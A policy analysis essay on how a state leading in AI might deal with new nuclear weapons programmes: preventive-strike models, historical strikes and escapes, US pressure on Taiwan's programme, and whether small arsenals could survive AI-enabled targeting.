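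The AI leader would also have to detect a programme much faster than American intelligence did in Syria, where about six years passed between the start of construction and the decisive photographs. Japan might need only one to three years to build a first device. Japan's government could hope to finish before anyone had proof, but the AI leader might act on suspicion alone.

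## When are nuclear programmes attacked, and when do they escape?

Governments have repeatedly considered bombing other countries' nuclear programmes. The United States considered striking China and North Korea, and India planned to strike Pakistan, but none of these strikes happened, and all three targets now have nuclear weapons. Iraq, Syria and Iran were attacked. Much of the difference seems to depend on how much the attacker expected to lose in a war, and an AI lead could change that expectation.

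### What an attacker weighs

A preventive attack makes sense if a rival's bomb would hurt the attacker more than a war to stop it. Debs and Monteiro (2014), in *Known Unknowns*, turned this idea into a formal model. One state can secretly invest in a bomb, and the other sees imperfect signs of the investment and chooses between peace and war. It weighs the harm the bomb would do by the chance that the programme exists. Since a strike may also fail, a simple version of the condition for attacking is

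r × s × L > C

where r is the chance that the programme is real, s is the chance that a strike would stop it, L is what the attacker would lose if the rival got the bomb, and C is the cost of the war. The basic model has no s, because it assumes that war always works.

Suppose that an attacker would lose influence and security worth $2 trillion if its rival got a bomb, and that a strike has a three-in-four chance of success.

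| Target | Cost of war | Attack pays if the chance of a real programme is above |
|---|---|---|
| Weak, with no protector | $150 billion | 10% |
| Strong armed forces | $900 billion | 60% |
| Protected by a nuclear power | $3 trillion | Attack never pays |

The figures are invented, but they show why weak states without a nuclear-armed protector have never managed to build the bomb. An attacker loses less in a war against a weak state. L is also larger, because a bomb improves a weak state's position more than a strong one's.

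A very strong attacker can easily go to war by mistake, since a 10 percent suspicion is enough for it to attack a weak target. Debs and Monteiro cite the American invasion of Iraq in 2003 as an example. They also argue that many governments abandon their programmes because they expect an attack, so counting actual attacks understates the effect of the threat. They know of no state that faced a credible threat of attack, finished a bomb in secret and then revealed it.

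Most strikes only delay a nuclear programme. In a longer version of the model, the target can start again after N years. If leaders care about the future almost as much as the present, attacking is worthwhile when the yearly loss from the target having the bomb would exceed C / (N + 1), where C is the cost of the war. A $150 billion war that delayed the programme by four years would be worth fighting to avoid a loss of more than $30 billion a year.

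### Better intelligence and mistaken wars

In the model, war is less likely when the AI leader has better intelligence. If a bomb is worth four times the cost of a war and ten times the cost of the programme, the model's formulas give these results.

| Chance of detecting a programme | Chance that the state builds | Chance of war | Share of wars that are mistaken |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 40% | 84% | 57% |
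| 80% | 63% | 75% | 25% |
| 95% | 0% | 0% | None |

If the attacker detects only half of all programmes, finding nothing does little to reassure it, and it often attacks without evidence. If it detects 80 percent, it is more willing to trust a clean result, which tempts the other state to build. Above 90 percent, the other state gives up on building because it would almost certainly be caught and attacked, so the attacker has no reason to fight.

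Real governments would not switch so abruptly. The model assumes that each side knows the other's costs and that every programme the attacker detects is real, but intelligence agencies also raise false alarms. The mechanism is still plausible, and it depends on other states knowing how well the leader can detect their programmes. An AI leader that kept its best detection methods secret would lose some of this deterrent effect. Other states might then start programmes that they would not have risked if they had known about those methods, and the leader might bomb those programmes.

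### Which programmes draw attacks

*Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (Fuhrmann and Kreps, 2009) was the first large statistical study of decisions to attack nuclear programmes. Fuhrmann and Kreps collected all the cases they could find between 1941 and 2000 in which a country attacked, or seriously considered attacking, the nuclear facilities of a state without nuclear weapons. They counted consideration as serious if, for example, a leader approved an attack that never happened, or a cabinet-level official argued for one in private.

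Countries were more likely to attack a nuclear programme, or plan to, if they had fought the target before, if the target was highly autocratic, or if their foreign policies diverged. The prospect of retaliation or international condemnation did not seem to deter them. In 2020 Fox and colleagues reran part of the analysis in the journal version, Fuhrmann and Kreps (2010), with the original data and code, and got the same estimate for past violence. That makes a calculation error unlikely, but it does not test the theory on new cases.

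The result on retaliation is hard to reconcile with some of the best-known escapes. One possible reason is that the study groups attacks that governments carried out with those they only considered. Fear of retaliation may stop a cabinet from ordering a strike without stopping it from discussing one. In *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*, Fuhrmann lists military costs among the reasons the United States did not attack China or North Korea.

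Fuhrmann's survey of past cases shows that peacetime attacks are unusual. Many raids took place during wars that had begun for other reasons. Iran damaged Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1980, days after Iraq invaded, and Iraq repeatedly bombed an unfinished Iranian power station at Bushehr. Every state that was attacked before it had nuclear weapons was undemocratic, although several democracies had also considered or built a bomb. He thinks an attack on a military ally is extremely unlikely.

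### Iraq, 1981

On 7 June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-supplied research reactor near Baghdad that was under international inspection. The attack killed ten Iraqi soldiers and a French civilian. Israel's prime minister, Menachem Begin, said that Saddam Hussein would otherwise have produced several bombs and brought about another Holocaust.

Later research makes this doubtful. Reiter argues in *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the “Success” at Osiraq* that the reactor was poorly suited to making plutonium. France had also promised to shut the reactor down if it found Iraq using it for weapons, according to the University of Southern California's Dornsife college.

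The raid left Iraq's scientists and its wider nuclear effort largely intact. Braut-Hegghammer's *Revisiting Osirak*, which draws on new Iraqi sources, finds that the raid prompted Iraq to begin a secret weapons programme but also forced it onto a slower, harder technical route. She concludes that ten years later Iraq was on the threshold of being able to build nuclear weapons. Hymans is less impressed by this progress, because Iraq had still not made any weapons-grade uranium by then.

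On either account, the raid did not end the danger of an Iraqi bomb. It may have delayed one if Iraq would have started a serious programme without the raid, but nobody can know whether it would have. The 1991 war and the inspections that followed did far more to stop Iraq. Even in that war, American bombers missed some nuclear sites because nobody in Washington knew about them.

### Syria, 2007

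Syria's reactor at al-Kibar was an easier target because it was a single building that had not yet begun operating. Israel's prime minister, Ehud Olmert, asked President George W. Bush to bomb it. Bush wrote in his memoir that the air force could easily have destroyed it, but he feared the reaction if the United States bombed a sovereign country without warning. Israel carried out the strike itself in September 2007.

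Syria then bulldozed the remains, apparently to keep inspectors from learning more. It did not retaliate, and few foreign leaders criticised Israel. There is no public evidence that Syria built another reactor, which makes this the most successful of the attacks. But civil war broke out in Syria in 2011, so no one can say how long the raid alone would have delayed the programme. Outsiders also do not know whether Syria had other weapons facilities that survived.

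### Iran since 2025

Iran's programme was much larger and more dispersed. The enrichment plant at Natanz became public knowledge in 2002, almost 23 years before Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites. In the meantime, the two countries relied on sanctions, negotiations and sabotage. Stuxnet, the best-known sabotage and a computer worm widely attributed to them, wrecked about a thousand centrifuges at Natanz around 2010. Iran replaced them and kept enriching.

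The 12-day campaign of June 2025 destroyed or badly damaged all of Iran's enrichment plants except one at Isfahan, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). i24NEWS's *IAEA raises alarm over lack of access to Iran’s Isfahan enrichment plant* (2026) reports that Iran had told the IAEA about the Isfahan plant only a day before the war began. Inspectors have never seen it. In November 2026 the IAEA did not know exactly where it was or whether it held nuclear material, according to The Jerusalem Post's *UN nuclear watchdog raises alarm over uninspected Iran uranium enrichment plant*.

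The United States and Israel went to war with Iran again in early 2026. Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, says in Israel National News' *IAEA* (2026) that by September inspectors had gone six months with almost no access to Iranian nuclear facilities. Inspectors have not returned to any of the sites bombed in 2025.

If American intelligence was right in March 2026 that Iran had not resumed enriching uranium, the first campaign stopped enrichment for at least nine months, and possibly much longer. But nobody outside Iran can confirm how much enriched uranium it still has. It is too early to tell whether the attacks will make Iran more determined to build a bomb, as the Osirak raid did in Iraq.

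Older cases suggest that attacks rarely cause long delays. Countries attacked nuclear facilities 16 times between 1942 and 2007. The peacetime raids caused modest delays, and the wartime raids often missed or hit the wrong sites. The most effective attacks came well before the target was close to a bomb, when the attacker's legal case was weakest.

### How China escaped

President John F. Kennedy was deeply worried about a Chinese bomb in the early 1960s. His officials discussed sending Taiwanese saboteurs into China and using small nuclear weapons against its nuclear plants. They decided against an attack partly because the military consequences looked too serious. Soviet help had already ended, so China's size and enormous army probably protected it more than any ally did.

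When the Soviet Union considered its own attack in 1969, China already had a few nuclear weapons it might have used to retaliate. China's huge population and territory would also have made a wider war extremely damaging to the Soviet Union.

Some risk of attack can remain after a country's first nuclear test, until it has enough well-protected weapons to make retaliation likely. Some American officials called for preventive strikes on the Soviet Union in the 1950s, after it had the bomb. A state that feared an AI-leading power might need one to three years to build a first device, and could remain vulnerable for years after that.

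### How Pakistan escaped

Indian prime ministers considered destroying Pakistan's enrichment plant at Kahuta, with Israeli help, in 1982, 1984 and 1986–87. Indira Gandhi approved a plan, then called off the raid at the last minute.

Pakistan could have hit back, and its officials considered attacking India's nuclear facilities in 1984. A raid on Kahuta might well have started a full-scale war. Indian officials also feared that "the international community would condemn us". The United States protected Pakistan because it cared more about the war in Afghanistan than about the nuclear programme. Pakistan would have been least able to resist an American attack, but one was unlikely while that war continued.

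### How North Korea escaped

In 1994 the United States came close to attacking North Korea's nuclear complex at Yongbyon. William Perry, the defence secretary, later said that he and his colleagues "were prepared to risk a war to stop it". South Korea had considered a raid of its own as early as 1991.

Bombing the reactor at Yongbyon would not have stopped North Korea from firing on Seoul with its conventional artillery and rockets. It would also have left the one or two nuclear weapons that American intelligence suspected North Korea already had. And the United States had an alternative to war, the 1994 agreement to freeze plutonium production.

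That agreement did not stop North Korea's secret enrichment work, but it froze the plutonium programme for eight years without a war, which is probably longer than any delay the Osirak raid achieved.

### How AI could make attacks cheaper

An AI leader might find more of a programme's sites before attacking and destroy them with fewer aircraft. Cyberattacks could damage equipment without an open act of war. These changes would raise s and lower C in the formula. Finding more sites matters most against large programmes such as Iran's, where missing one plant can undo much of the benefit of an attack.

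An AI leader would also need less help from other states to attack a nuclear programme, and a sufficiently powerful one could go ahead even if they refused. Israel asked Iran to join an attack on Iraq's programme in 1977, and India wanted Israeli support against Pakistan. In the 1970s the Soviet Union asked the United States to help attack a South African enrichment plant, but the United States declined, and South Africa went on to build nuclear weapons.

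A large gap in power may make an attack more likely. *Unfair fights*, a study of preventive conflict and new nuclear programmes, finds the risk higher when the two sides start further apart in power. This contradicts the common belief that war is most likely when a rising state is about to catch up with its rival. A state facing an AI leader would be far from catching up.

Cheaper weapons would not weaken every deterrent to an attack, however. Bush thought bombing the Syrian reactor would be militarily simple but refused because of the diplomatic consequences. Better AI would not have given him a public justification. It also would not protect a city such as Seoul from conventional retaliation, unless the leading state could destroy the opponent's artillery almost at once. Allies and trading partners might be more alarmed by an unprovoked attack if the attacker was already pulling far ahead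 of them.

### Why an AI leader might wait

An AI leader that expected to be able to neutralise a small arsenal soon would lose less by letting another state finish one. If the $2 trillion loss in the earlier example is spread evenly over ten years, the bomb costs the leader $200 billion a year. If the leader is 80 percent sure that the programme is real, and a strike still has a 75 percent chance of success, the expected benefit of striking is $120 billion for each year that the bomb would have restrained the leader.

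| Target | Cost of war | Attack pays if the bomb would restrain the leader for more than |
|---|---|---|
| Weak, with no protector | $150 billion | 1.25 years |
| Strong armed forces | $900 billion | 7.5 years |
| Strong armed forces, after AI cuts the cost of war | $300 billion | 2.5 years |

If the leader expected to neutralise the bomb two years after its completion, it would attack the weak state but not the strong one, even after the fall in the costs of war. If it expected to need four years, the lower costs would lead it to attack the strong state too.

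This calculation assumes that every year is equally important. A leader that thought the next two years would decide its position for good might fear a bomb during those years far more than one that appeared later. A short takeoff would also make modest delays more useful, because a two-year setback from a raid, which might be disappointing in an ordinary rivalry, could last until the takeoff ended. Waiting looks best if the leader is confident that its advantage will keep growing and that one or two foreign bombs will not disrupt it.

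### How far the evidence reaches

Past cases better support the idea that governments attack nuclear programmes when the risks are lower than the idea that they hold back to wait for new technology. Israel struck when it expected fairly low risks and could concentrate on a single reactor. Potential attackers expected much greater risks in China, Pakistan and North Korea, and held back. No known case tests whether a government would tolerate a rival's bomb because it expected new technology to make the weapon useless within a few years.

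Even the evidence on the risks and difficulty of attacking mostly concerns bitter enemies. The United States could easily have bombed many nuclear programmes it left alone. If the United States led in AI, Japan and Germany would be unusual targets, since both are democracies and American allies. Their past safety is weak evidence about a future in which they built weapons specifically to resist American demands, but it suggests that Washington would try other means before bombing them.

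If China led in AI, Japan would be in greater danger. The two countries have fought major wars and have opposed interests, although Japan is still a democracy. While Japan built a bomb, its best protection would be its alliance with the United States. Montgomery and Yoshihara (2026) argue that American supporters of allied nuclear weapons neglect the difference between "managed" and "unmanaged" proliferation, and so underestimate the danger to the ally. If Washington approved of a Japanese programme, it could keep deterring a Chinese attack until the weapons were ready. If Japan built them against American wishes, it might lose that protection when China had most reason to strike.

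## Could an AI leader stop an ally? Taiwan's programme

If an AI leader also protected a country, it might be able to stop that country's bomb programme without attacking it. The United States stopped Taiwan's programme this way in the 1970s, but Taiwan soon resumed work and the United States had to stop it again in 1988. Taiwan gave in both times because it depended on the United States.

### From China's test to Taiwan's reactor

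When communist China tested its first nuclear bomb in October 1964, Taiwan's Nationalist leaders concluded that American nuclear forces might not deter an attack from the mainland. Two years later President Chiang Kai-shek began a secret nuclear weapons project at the Chungshan institute, a military research centre, according to Cheung's *How a CIA informant stopped Taiwan from developing nuclear weapons*.

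The United States learned of the project almost immediately. According to declassified records described in Burr (1999), *New Archival Evidence on Taiwanese "Nuclear Intentions", 1966-1976*, a history professor with contacts in Taiwan's security bureaucracy told the American embassy in June 1966 that Chiang was behind it. The armed forces wanted to buy a reactor from the German company Siemens. The deal fell through, apparently because Chiang's science adviser, Wu Ta-you, convinced him that the weapons plan cost too much and would lead to a confrontation with Washington.

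In 1969 the United States refused to sell Taiwan a plant for extracting plutonium, but Canada sold it a research reactor, which began operating in 1973. India used a reactor of the same model to make plutonium for its 1974 test. In November 1972 the CIA concluded that Taiwan intended to develop the ability to make and test a nuclear device, but doubted that it would go further, since a bomb might provoke China and alienate the United States.

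President Richard Nixon visited Beijing in February 1972, and in 1974 the United States removed its nuclear weapons from Taiwan. The new US relationship with China gave Taiwan more reason to want a bomb and Washington more reason to prevent it from getting one.

### The pressure of 1976 and 1977

The United States first put pressure on the suppliers. After Taiwan tried to order a plutonium plant from a West German company in 1972, American diplomats objected in both Bonn and Taipei. The company withdrew in February 1973. Taiwan's foreign minister then told the American ambassador that his government had decided not to buy the plant.

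In 1976 IAEA inspectors found signs of secret plutonium work at the Institute for Nuclear Energy Research (INER), which the armed forces controlled. Washington protested, and in September Premier Chiang Ching-kuo publicly promised that Taiwan would not develop nuclear weapons or acquire the technology to extract plutonium. By January 1977 INER was discussing that technology with a Dutch company, according to *U.S. Opposed Taiwanese Bomb during 1970s* (Burr, 2007).

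American experts inspected INER that month. Soon afterwards the United States learned that the reactor's fuel pond had an exit that inspectors were not monitoring, though nobody found any material missing. On 26 March 1977 President Jimmy Carter's administration sent its ambassador a long list of demands. Taiwan was to suspend the reactor, transfer its plutonium to the United States and end all work on making fissile material. It was also to avoid any activity that Washington judged useful for a bomb.

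Chiang accepted within about three weeks. Taiwan closed a small plutonium laboratory and shut down the reactor, telling most INER staff that this was for routine maintenance. But by the summer of 1978 American inspectors suspected a secret uranium enrichment project at Chungshan. When the ambassador raised it, Chiang complained that the United States treated his country "in a fashion which few other countries would tolerate". He then promised again, in writing, that Taiwan would not build nuclear weapons.

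### The work of the 1980s

The 1977 agreement was ambiguous enough for Taiwan to interpret parts of it in its own favour, according to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Taiwan's Former Nuclear Weapons Program*, which summarises a history by David Albright and Andrea Stricker. The agreement also left INER and its scientists in place. The United States let the reactor restart in 1978 under stricter conditions.

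Taiwan had more to fear after January 1979, when the United States recognised the government in Beijing. The US defence treaty with Taiwan was also due to expire. At about that time, a senior Taiwanese official argued at a defence symposium for developing nuclear weapons, saying "we need not keep the promise strictly and suffer". Others at the symposium disagreed.

In 1985 General Hau Pei-tsun, Taiwan's most powerful military officer, ordered INER to develop the ability to produce nuclear weapons within three to six months once told to. The armed forces thought they could hold out against a Chinese attack for only about that long. The Diplomat's *Taiwan's 20th Century Brush With a Nuclear Capability* (2019) suggests that the short timeline had another advantage, since a few months would probably be too little time for Beijing or Washington to stop the work.

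Taiwan also began building a secret plutonium plant. Taiwan had no developed plan for using nuclear weapons, and Albright and Stricker think its leaders expected that announcing a bomb would be enough to deter China.

### Chang Hsien-yi and the shutdown

Colonel Chang Hsien-yi, INER's deputy director, became a regular CIA informant in 1984 and met an American officer every few months at a safe house in Taipei. He says he feared that a bomb would lead to war with China. On 9 January 1988, the day after his wife and children left for Japan, he flew to the United States on a false passport from the CIA, according to the BBC's *The man who helped prevent a nuclear crisis*.

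Chiang Ching-kuo, by then president, was dying, and the Reagan administration feared that Hau would seize power and order nuclear weapons. Chiang died that month. Washington pressed his successor, Lee Teng-hui, to end the programme, and Lee agreed within weeks. The reactor closed permanently, and workers filled the unfinished plutonium plant with concrete, which took 50 trucks and most of the island's concrete output for a day. The main steps took less than a year, although removing most of the reactor's used fuel took several years.

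The BBC reports that Taiwan was thought to be one or two years from a bomb. Burr points out that Taiwan had not yet separated any plutonium, so this estimate assumes that the secret plant would have worked.

Chang says the Americans already had the evidence and needed him only to confirm it. Albright told Cheung that Chang was the most important informant because his information meant Taiwan could no longer deny the programme. For years its officials had answered every suspicion with a plausible civilian explanation.

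### What made Taiwan give way

If Taiwan had defied the United States in 1988, it would have risked losing its closest partner, the enriched uranium for its power stations, and imports its armed forces and industry needed. The threat to its fuel was especially credible because the United States was its main supplier and a 1978 law let the president suspend nuclear exports to countries that broke their agreements. The available records do not show which of these losses Taiwan's leaders feared most.

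Dependence also made Taiwan easier to watch, because Washington could send its own inspectors and recruit people inside the programme. Burr adds that Taiwan's leaders could give way without worrying about public opinion, because they ran an authoritarian state. A government in Seoul or Tokyo would have to explain such a retreat to its voters, though most Japanese voters would probably welcome it.

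Albright and Stricker emphasise that Taiwan gave up its programme while it still feared China and did not fully trust the United States. A protector may therefore be able to stop an ally from building a bomb without solving the ally's security problem. But the same fear had helped restart Taiwan's work after 1977, so the protector would have to keep checking that the work had not resumed.

South Korea's programme in the 1970s followed a similar course. *Atomic Assurance* (Lanoszka, 2018) dates its first feasibility studies to 1970 and serious work to 1972, after American troop cuts. President Park Chung-hee reportedly wanted bombs by 1977 (History News Network, *Secret South Korean Nuclear Weapons Program Created Anxiety in Washington in Mid-1970s*). South Korea cancelled the programme in 1975 under American pressure and joined the NPT. Suspicions returned when Carter planned to withdraw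 all American ground troops. In the early 1980s, South Korea broke its inspection agreement by researching plutonium.

### Threatening to abandon an ally

*Alliance Coercion and Nuclear Restraint* (Gerzhoy, 2015), which mainly examines West Germany between 1954 and 1969, argues that security guarantees alone may not stop an ally from seeking a bomb. An ally in danger can never be sure that its protector will stay, so it may want both the guarantee and a bomb. To prevent this, the protector must threaten to leave if the ally goes ahead and promise to stay if it stops. This should work best on allies that depend heavily on the protector for their defence.

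Gerzhoy's account helps explain why 12 of the 27 countries under American protection during the Cold War explored or pursued nuclear weapons. In *Article Review 50*, Miller (2016) calls Gerzhoy's article a major contribution but asks how much reassurance is enough. West Germany hosted hundreds of thousands of American troops, yet its interest in a bomb revived when the United States dropped a plan for a jointly controlled nuclear force.

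Lanoszka's more basic objection is that if an ally wants a bomb because it fears abandonment, threatening to abandon it will make the fear worse. He thinks the protector does better to use its economic and technological power, provided the ally depends on the protector for more than defence. The two accounts are partly compatible because Gerzhoy's threat comes with a promise, but the ally has to believe both.

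### Programmes that never began

Miller (2014), in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions*, argues that the threat of American sanctions deters governments that depend on the United States from starting nuclear weapons programmes. Most such governments have decided not to start since the late 1970s, when American laws made the threat credible. The governments that start anyway tend to be isolated and have less to lose, so sanctions seldom stop them. Miller therefore considers the poor record of sanctions against existing programmes misleading, and supports the argument with statistics for 1950 to 2000 and case studies of South Korea and Taiwan.

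Suppose 20 governments want a bomb. Sixteen depend on American trade and protection, and they drop the idea because they expect sanctions. The other four go ahead, the United States sanctions them, and one gives up. American policy has then stopped 17 of the 20, or 85 percent, but counting only the cases where sanctions were imposed would give a success rate of 25 percent.

The 16 would have left the same record if they had never wanted a bomb. Researchers can control for wealth, enemies and alliances, but they cannot directly observe a decision not to start a weapons programme. Critics in an H-Diplo/ISSF discussion of Miller's later book also point out that supplier countries tightened their export controls at about the same time. Lanoszka doubts that other governments learned much from the pressure on Taiwan and South Korea, because Washington applied it quietly.

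Miller's finding probably still holds in part. *Hegemony and nuclear proliferation* (Miller 2014) adds that sanctions can stop a programme already under way if the government depends on the United States and had underestimated the risk, as Taiwan's apparently had. An ally considering a bomb today can learn from Taiwan's example.

### If the protector led in AI

If the United States led in AI, it could threaten to withhold its best models and chips from an ally, as well as military protection and nuclear fuel. A fuel embargo works slowly, because a power station can keep running on the fuel it already has. Access to models could end much faster, since an American AI company could close an ally's accounts in an afternoon. Chips the ally had already bought would keep working, but it would fall further behind without new ones.

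This is the kind of economic and technological pressure that Lanoszka prefers, because the United States could apply it without withdrawing troops. It would be strongest against a country that relied on American AI. Forethought encourages middle powers to adopt AI widely, partly because AI companies would then lose more by cutting them off. But the ally would lose more too, and in a dispute over nuclear weapons the American government, not the companies, would probably decide whether to cut it off.

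Threats of this kind would be best suited to an ally that mainly feared China and wanted a bomb because it doubted American help. If an ally feared the United States itself, losing access to American AI would be the kind of coercion it wanted a bomb to prevent. Washington could stop the programme but convince the ally's politicians that they had been right to want a bomb. Washington would also have to offer a believable reward for stopping. The American think tank CNAS (2019) argued that Washington had weakened its own threats by continuing to punish adversaries that limited their nuclear programmes.

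Allies may also have leverage over an AI leader. When Taiwan's nuclear programme ended in 1988, its largest chipmaker, TSMC, was only a year old, and the United States could have managed without Taiwanese goods. TSMC now makes an estimated 90 percent of the world's most advanced chips, Cheung reports, so a break with Taiwan could deprive the United States of the chips its AI depends on.

Japan's experience in 1977 suggests how much this could matter. While Carter was forcing Taiwan to close its plutonium laboratory, his administration also objected to a much larger Japanese plant at Tokai. It had a legal right to intervene, but Prime Minister Takeo Fukuda called the plant "a life or death issue", and the two governments agreed to let it operate for a two-year trial. Lanoszka notes that the United States could not have imposed economic sanctions on Japan without hurting its own economy. Japan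 was also too valuable an ally against the Soviet Union to alienate.

The United States might have the least leverage over an ally early in a takeoff, when the ally would have to start building a bomb, because it would still depend heavily on the ally's chips. Its leverage might be greatest later, once it could make its own.

US pressure in 1977 did not end Taiwan's nuclear ambitions, but Taiwan still had no bomb ten years later. A delay like that would last longer than a short AI takeoff. Japan would be harder to stop in time than Taiwan was, because it already has separated plutonium.

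### A leader with no alliance to withdraw

An AI leader has much less influence over a country it does not protect. In the 1960s President Lyndon Johnson's administration found that economic embargoes could not stop China from building a bomb. Burr contrasts China with Taiwan, which usually gave in to American pressure, although Washington had to keep applying it.

If China led in AI, it could not threaten to withdraw troops or protection from Japan, because it provides neither. Japan's armed forces would also be unlikely to rely on Chinese models. China could restrict trade, including sales of AI and minerals. Its other main option would be force, but threats of force would strengthen the case for a Japanese bomb.

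China might do better by putting pressure on the United States. American presidents opposed Taiwan's programme in the 1970s largely because they wanted good relations with Beijing. American and Chinese officials met to exchange some information about Taiwan's nuclear work. If China led in AI, it could press Washington to restrain Japan by offering access to its technology or threatening to withhold it. Washington would have less reason to agree if it thought a Japanese bomb would help make up for America's lag in AI.

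## Would a small new arsenal survive an AI-enabled first strike?

A new nuclear state would probably have between 10 and 100 warheads in its first decade or two, and no nuclear-powered submarines. North Korea has assembled about 60 warheads in the twenty years since its first test. To disarm the new state, the AI-leading power would have to destroy the weapons on the ground, stop the order to fire from getting through, or shoot down whatever was launched. The new state has several ways to make the attacker unsure that a strike would succeed, but most of them also make an accident or an unauthorised launch more likely.

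### Ways to protect a few warheads

Aircraft would probably be the quickest choice, as they were for France, but missiles can destroy an airbase in minutes. The owner could scatter its aircraft among civilian airports or keep some in the air with weapons on board. The United States kept armed bombers in the air for years, and in 1966 one of them, carrying four hydrogen bombs, collided with a tanker plane over Spain. The conventional explosives in two of the bombs went off and spread plutonium around the village of Palomares.

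Tunnels protect weapons well. Lalwani told 80,000 Hours that some command bunkers are 700 metres deep, enough to survive a direct nuclear hit. But a missile launcher has to come out to fire, and an attacker that knows where the entrances are can try to block them. That gives the owner a reason to bring its missiles out early in a crisis.

North Korea relies mainly on truck-mounted launchers, and it already had many road-mobile missiles when it acquired nuclear weapons. 38 North's *Is North Korea Pursuing a “Juche-Oriented” Nuclear Triad?* (2026) counts over 200 launchers for short- and medium-range missiles that can carry either nuclear or conventional warheads. South Korea could also mix nuclear and conventional warheads across its missile force, which would give an attacker far more launchers to find. But an enemy bombing those launchers in a conventional war might unintentionally destroy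 nuclear weapons, and their owner might think a disarming strike had begun.

Safety rules can make mobile launchers easier to find. Most countries keep warheads off their launchers and under separate crews, according to *Nuclear Stability and the Hunt for Mobile Missiles* (2016), from the Foreign Policy Research Institute, an American think tank. An enemy can intercept the extra crews' and guards' communications and follow the convoy with satellites, drones or hacked security cameras. Japan, Germany and South Korea have many cameras and phones that an AI-leading power might hack. Keeping warheads mounted would reduce this activity, but would make a road accident or a disobedient crew much more dangerous.

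Diesel submarines running on batteries are harder to find than trucks, but most have to come near the surface regularly to recharge. A new nuclear state might have only one or two at sea, and an enemy could try to follow them from port. For South Korea, submarines would be more useful against China than against the United States, because its present missiles could not reach American cities from Korean waters.

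Any dispersed force also needs someone who can order it to fire if the capital is destroyed. Press (2019) points out in *NC3 and Crisis Instability* that dispersal protects little unless people beyond the top leaders can launch, since an attacker could otherwise disarm the country by killing those leaders. But giving more people that ability raises the risk of an unauthorized launch. Britain's submarines carry a sealed letter from the prime minister for use if the country has been destroyed, an arrangement that works only if the government trusts the crew completely.

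Command systems may be easier to attack than the weapons themselves. By Press's estimate, even the United States has only a few dozen critical command sites, and a newcomer might have a handful. The attacker would not need to destroy them all, because delaying the order to fire with a cyberattack could give its missiles time to reach the launchers.

Automation could shorten that delay, which is why it appeals to governments that doubt their deterrents. But *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green, 2019) warns that automated systems often perform badly in situations their designers did not foresee, and that opponents can deceive machine-learning systems with false data. An AI leader would presumably be very good at such deception, so a new nuclear state that automated its launch decisions might have weapons that failed to launch when needed or launched when they should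 not.

None of these measures helps if the weapons are at their usual bases when the attack comes. Pimpale notes that Russia and China keep their mobile launchers at their bases in peacetime. They can rely on their other forces to discourage a surprise attack, but a newcomer with ten launchers might have to keep several on the road at all times. Press warns that sending them out only in a crisis could look like preparation for a nuclear attack and provoke a first strike.

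### Hiders and finders

Once a launcher drops out of sight, the area that might contain it grows with the square of the time since anyone last saw it. At a speed of v, it could be anywhere in a circle of area

π × (v × t)²

after a time t. Suppose that it travels at 40 kilometres an hour, and that one nuclear warhead destroys any launcher within three kilometres.

| Time from last sighting to impact | Farthest the launcher could go | Area to attack | Warheads needed, at least |
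|---|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 20 km | 1,260 sq km | 45 |
| 10 minutes | 6.7 km | 140 sq km | 5 |
| 3 minutes | 2 km | 13 sq km | 1 |

Cutting the time from 30 minutes to three shrinks the area a hundredfold. The attacker would then need 10 warheads against ten launchers, instead of at least 450. Real launchers mostly keep to roads, which makes the area smaller. A small country also limits the area, and South Korea covers only about 100,000 square kilometres, compared with about 17 million for Russia.

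The time includes the flight of the attacker's missile. Pimpale calculates that a submarine-launched missile on a flattened path could travel 2,000 kilometres in 10 minutes. To get down to three minutes, the leader would need weapons it could redirect in flight or armed drones already close to the launchers, not just better analysis of satellite pictures.

The American political scientists Lieber and Press (2017) make the best-known case that nuclear arsenals are becoming easier to find and destroy. In *The New Era of Counterforce*, they argue that accurate weapons have weakened the protection of hardened shelters, while better sensors have weakened concealment. In a separate article, they add that highly accurate nuclear weapons could destroy hardened targets with almost no radioactive fallout. That might make a leader more willing to consider a first strike. Press accepts that finding mobile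 forces is still a major challenge, but he expects countries with little money, few weapons and little experience to have the most trouble hiding their forces. Japan or Germany would have the money but not the experience.

The physical limits on watching a country from space are easier to measure. Fetter and Sankaran (2024) calculate in *Emerging technologies and challenges to nuclear stability* that cameras in orbit can see the ground only about 30 percent of the time because of darkness and cloud. Radar works at night and through cloud, but good coverage takes many satellites. The most capable system in a 2007 Congressional Budget Office study had 21 radar satellites and could take detailed images of a given area only 20 to 40 percent of the time. Raising that to 75 percent would have taken 88 satellites at about $1 billion each.

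Radar satellites have since become much cheaper. The Finnish company ICEYE builds them for $5 million to $10 million each, although each surveys only about a hundredth as much ground as a satellite in the 2007 study. Matching 88 of those would take very roughly 8,800 small ones, at a total of $44 billion to $88 billion before launch and running costs. An AI leader with a fast-growing economy could afford that.

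In *Hide and Seek*, his 2021 MIT doctoral thesis, MacDonald simulated constellations of radar satellites and attacks on both a major nuclear power and a lesser one. He found that tracking mobile launchers would take at least 50 satellites and a few hundred billion dollars, and that countermeasures that were cheap or already available could defeat the system. In a 2023 talk, *Tracking Mobile Missiles from Space*, he argued that other scholars had underestimated the difficulty because they assumed that the owners would operate their launchers badly.

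An arsenal's owner can predict when satellites will pass overhead, so it can move launchers during gaps in coverage. According to a research proposal in the Stanton Foundation's *Stanton 2021 Nuclear Security Grant Program* (2021), a gap of tens of minutes lets a launcher move tens of kilometres unseen. If it then hides until the next gap, the attacker loses track of it and may not find it again. But a newcomer could use this method only if it knew about all the leader's sensors, including drones, hidden ground sensors and hacked cameras, which do not follow a published timetable.

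Disguise is another cheap defence. In the 1980s the Soviet Union worked on a mobile missile launcher that looked like an ordinary lorry. Fetter and Sankaran think even the best satellite images could not have distinguished it from the hundreds of thousands of lorries on Soviet roads. They also suggest that AI could generate hundreds of false radio signals for each real one. A country might not practise all its tricks in peacetime, so an attacker could not be confident that its software would detect them in war.

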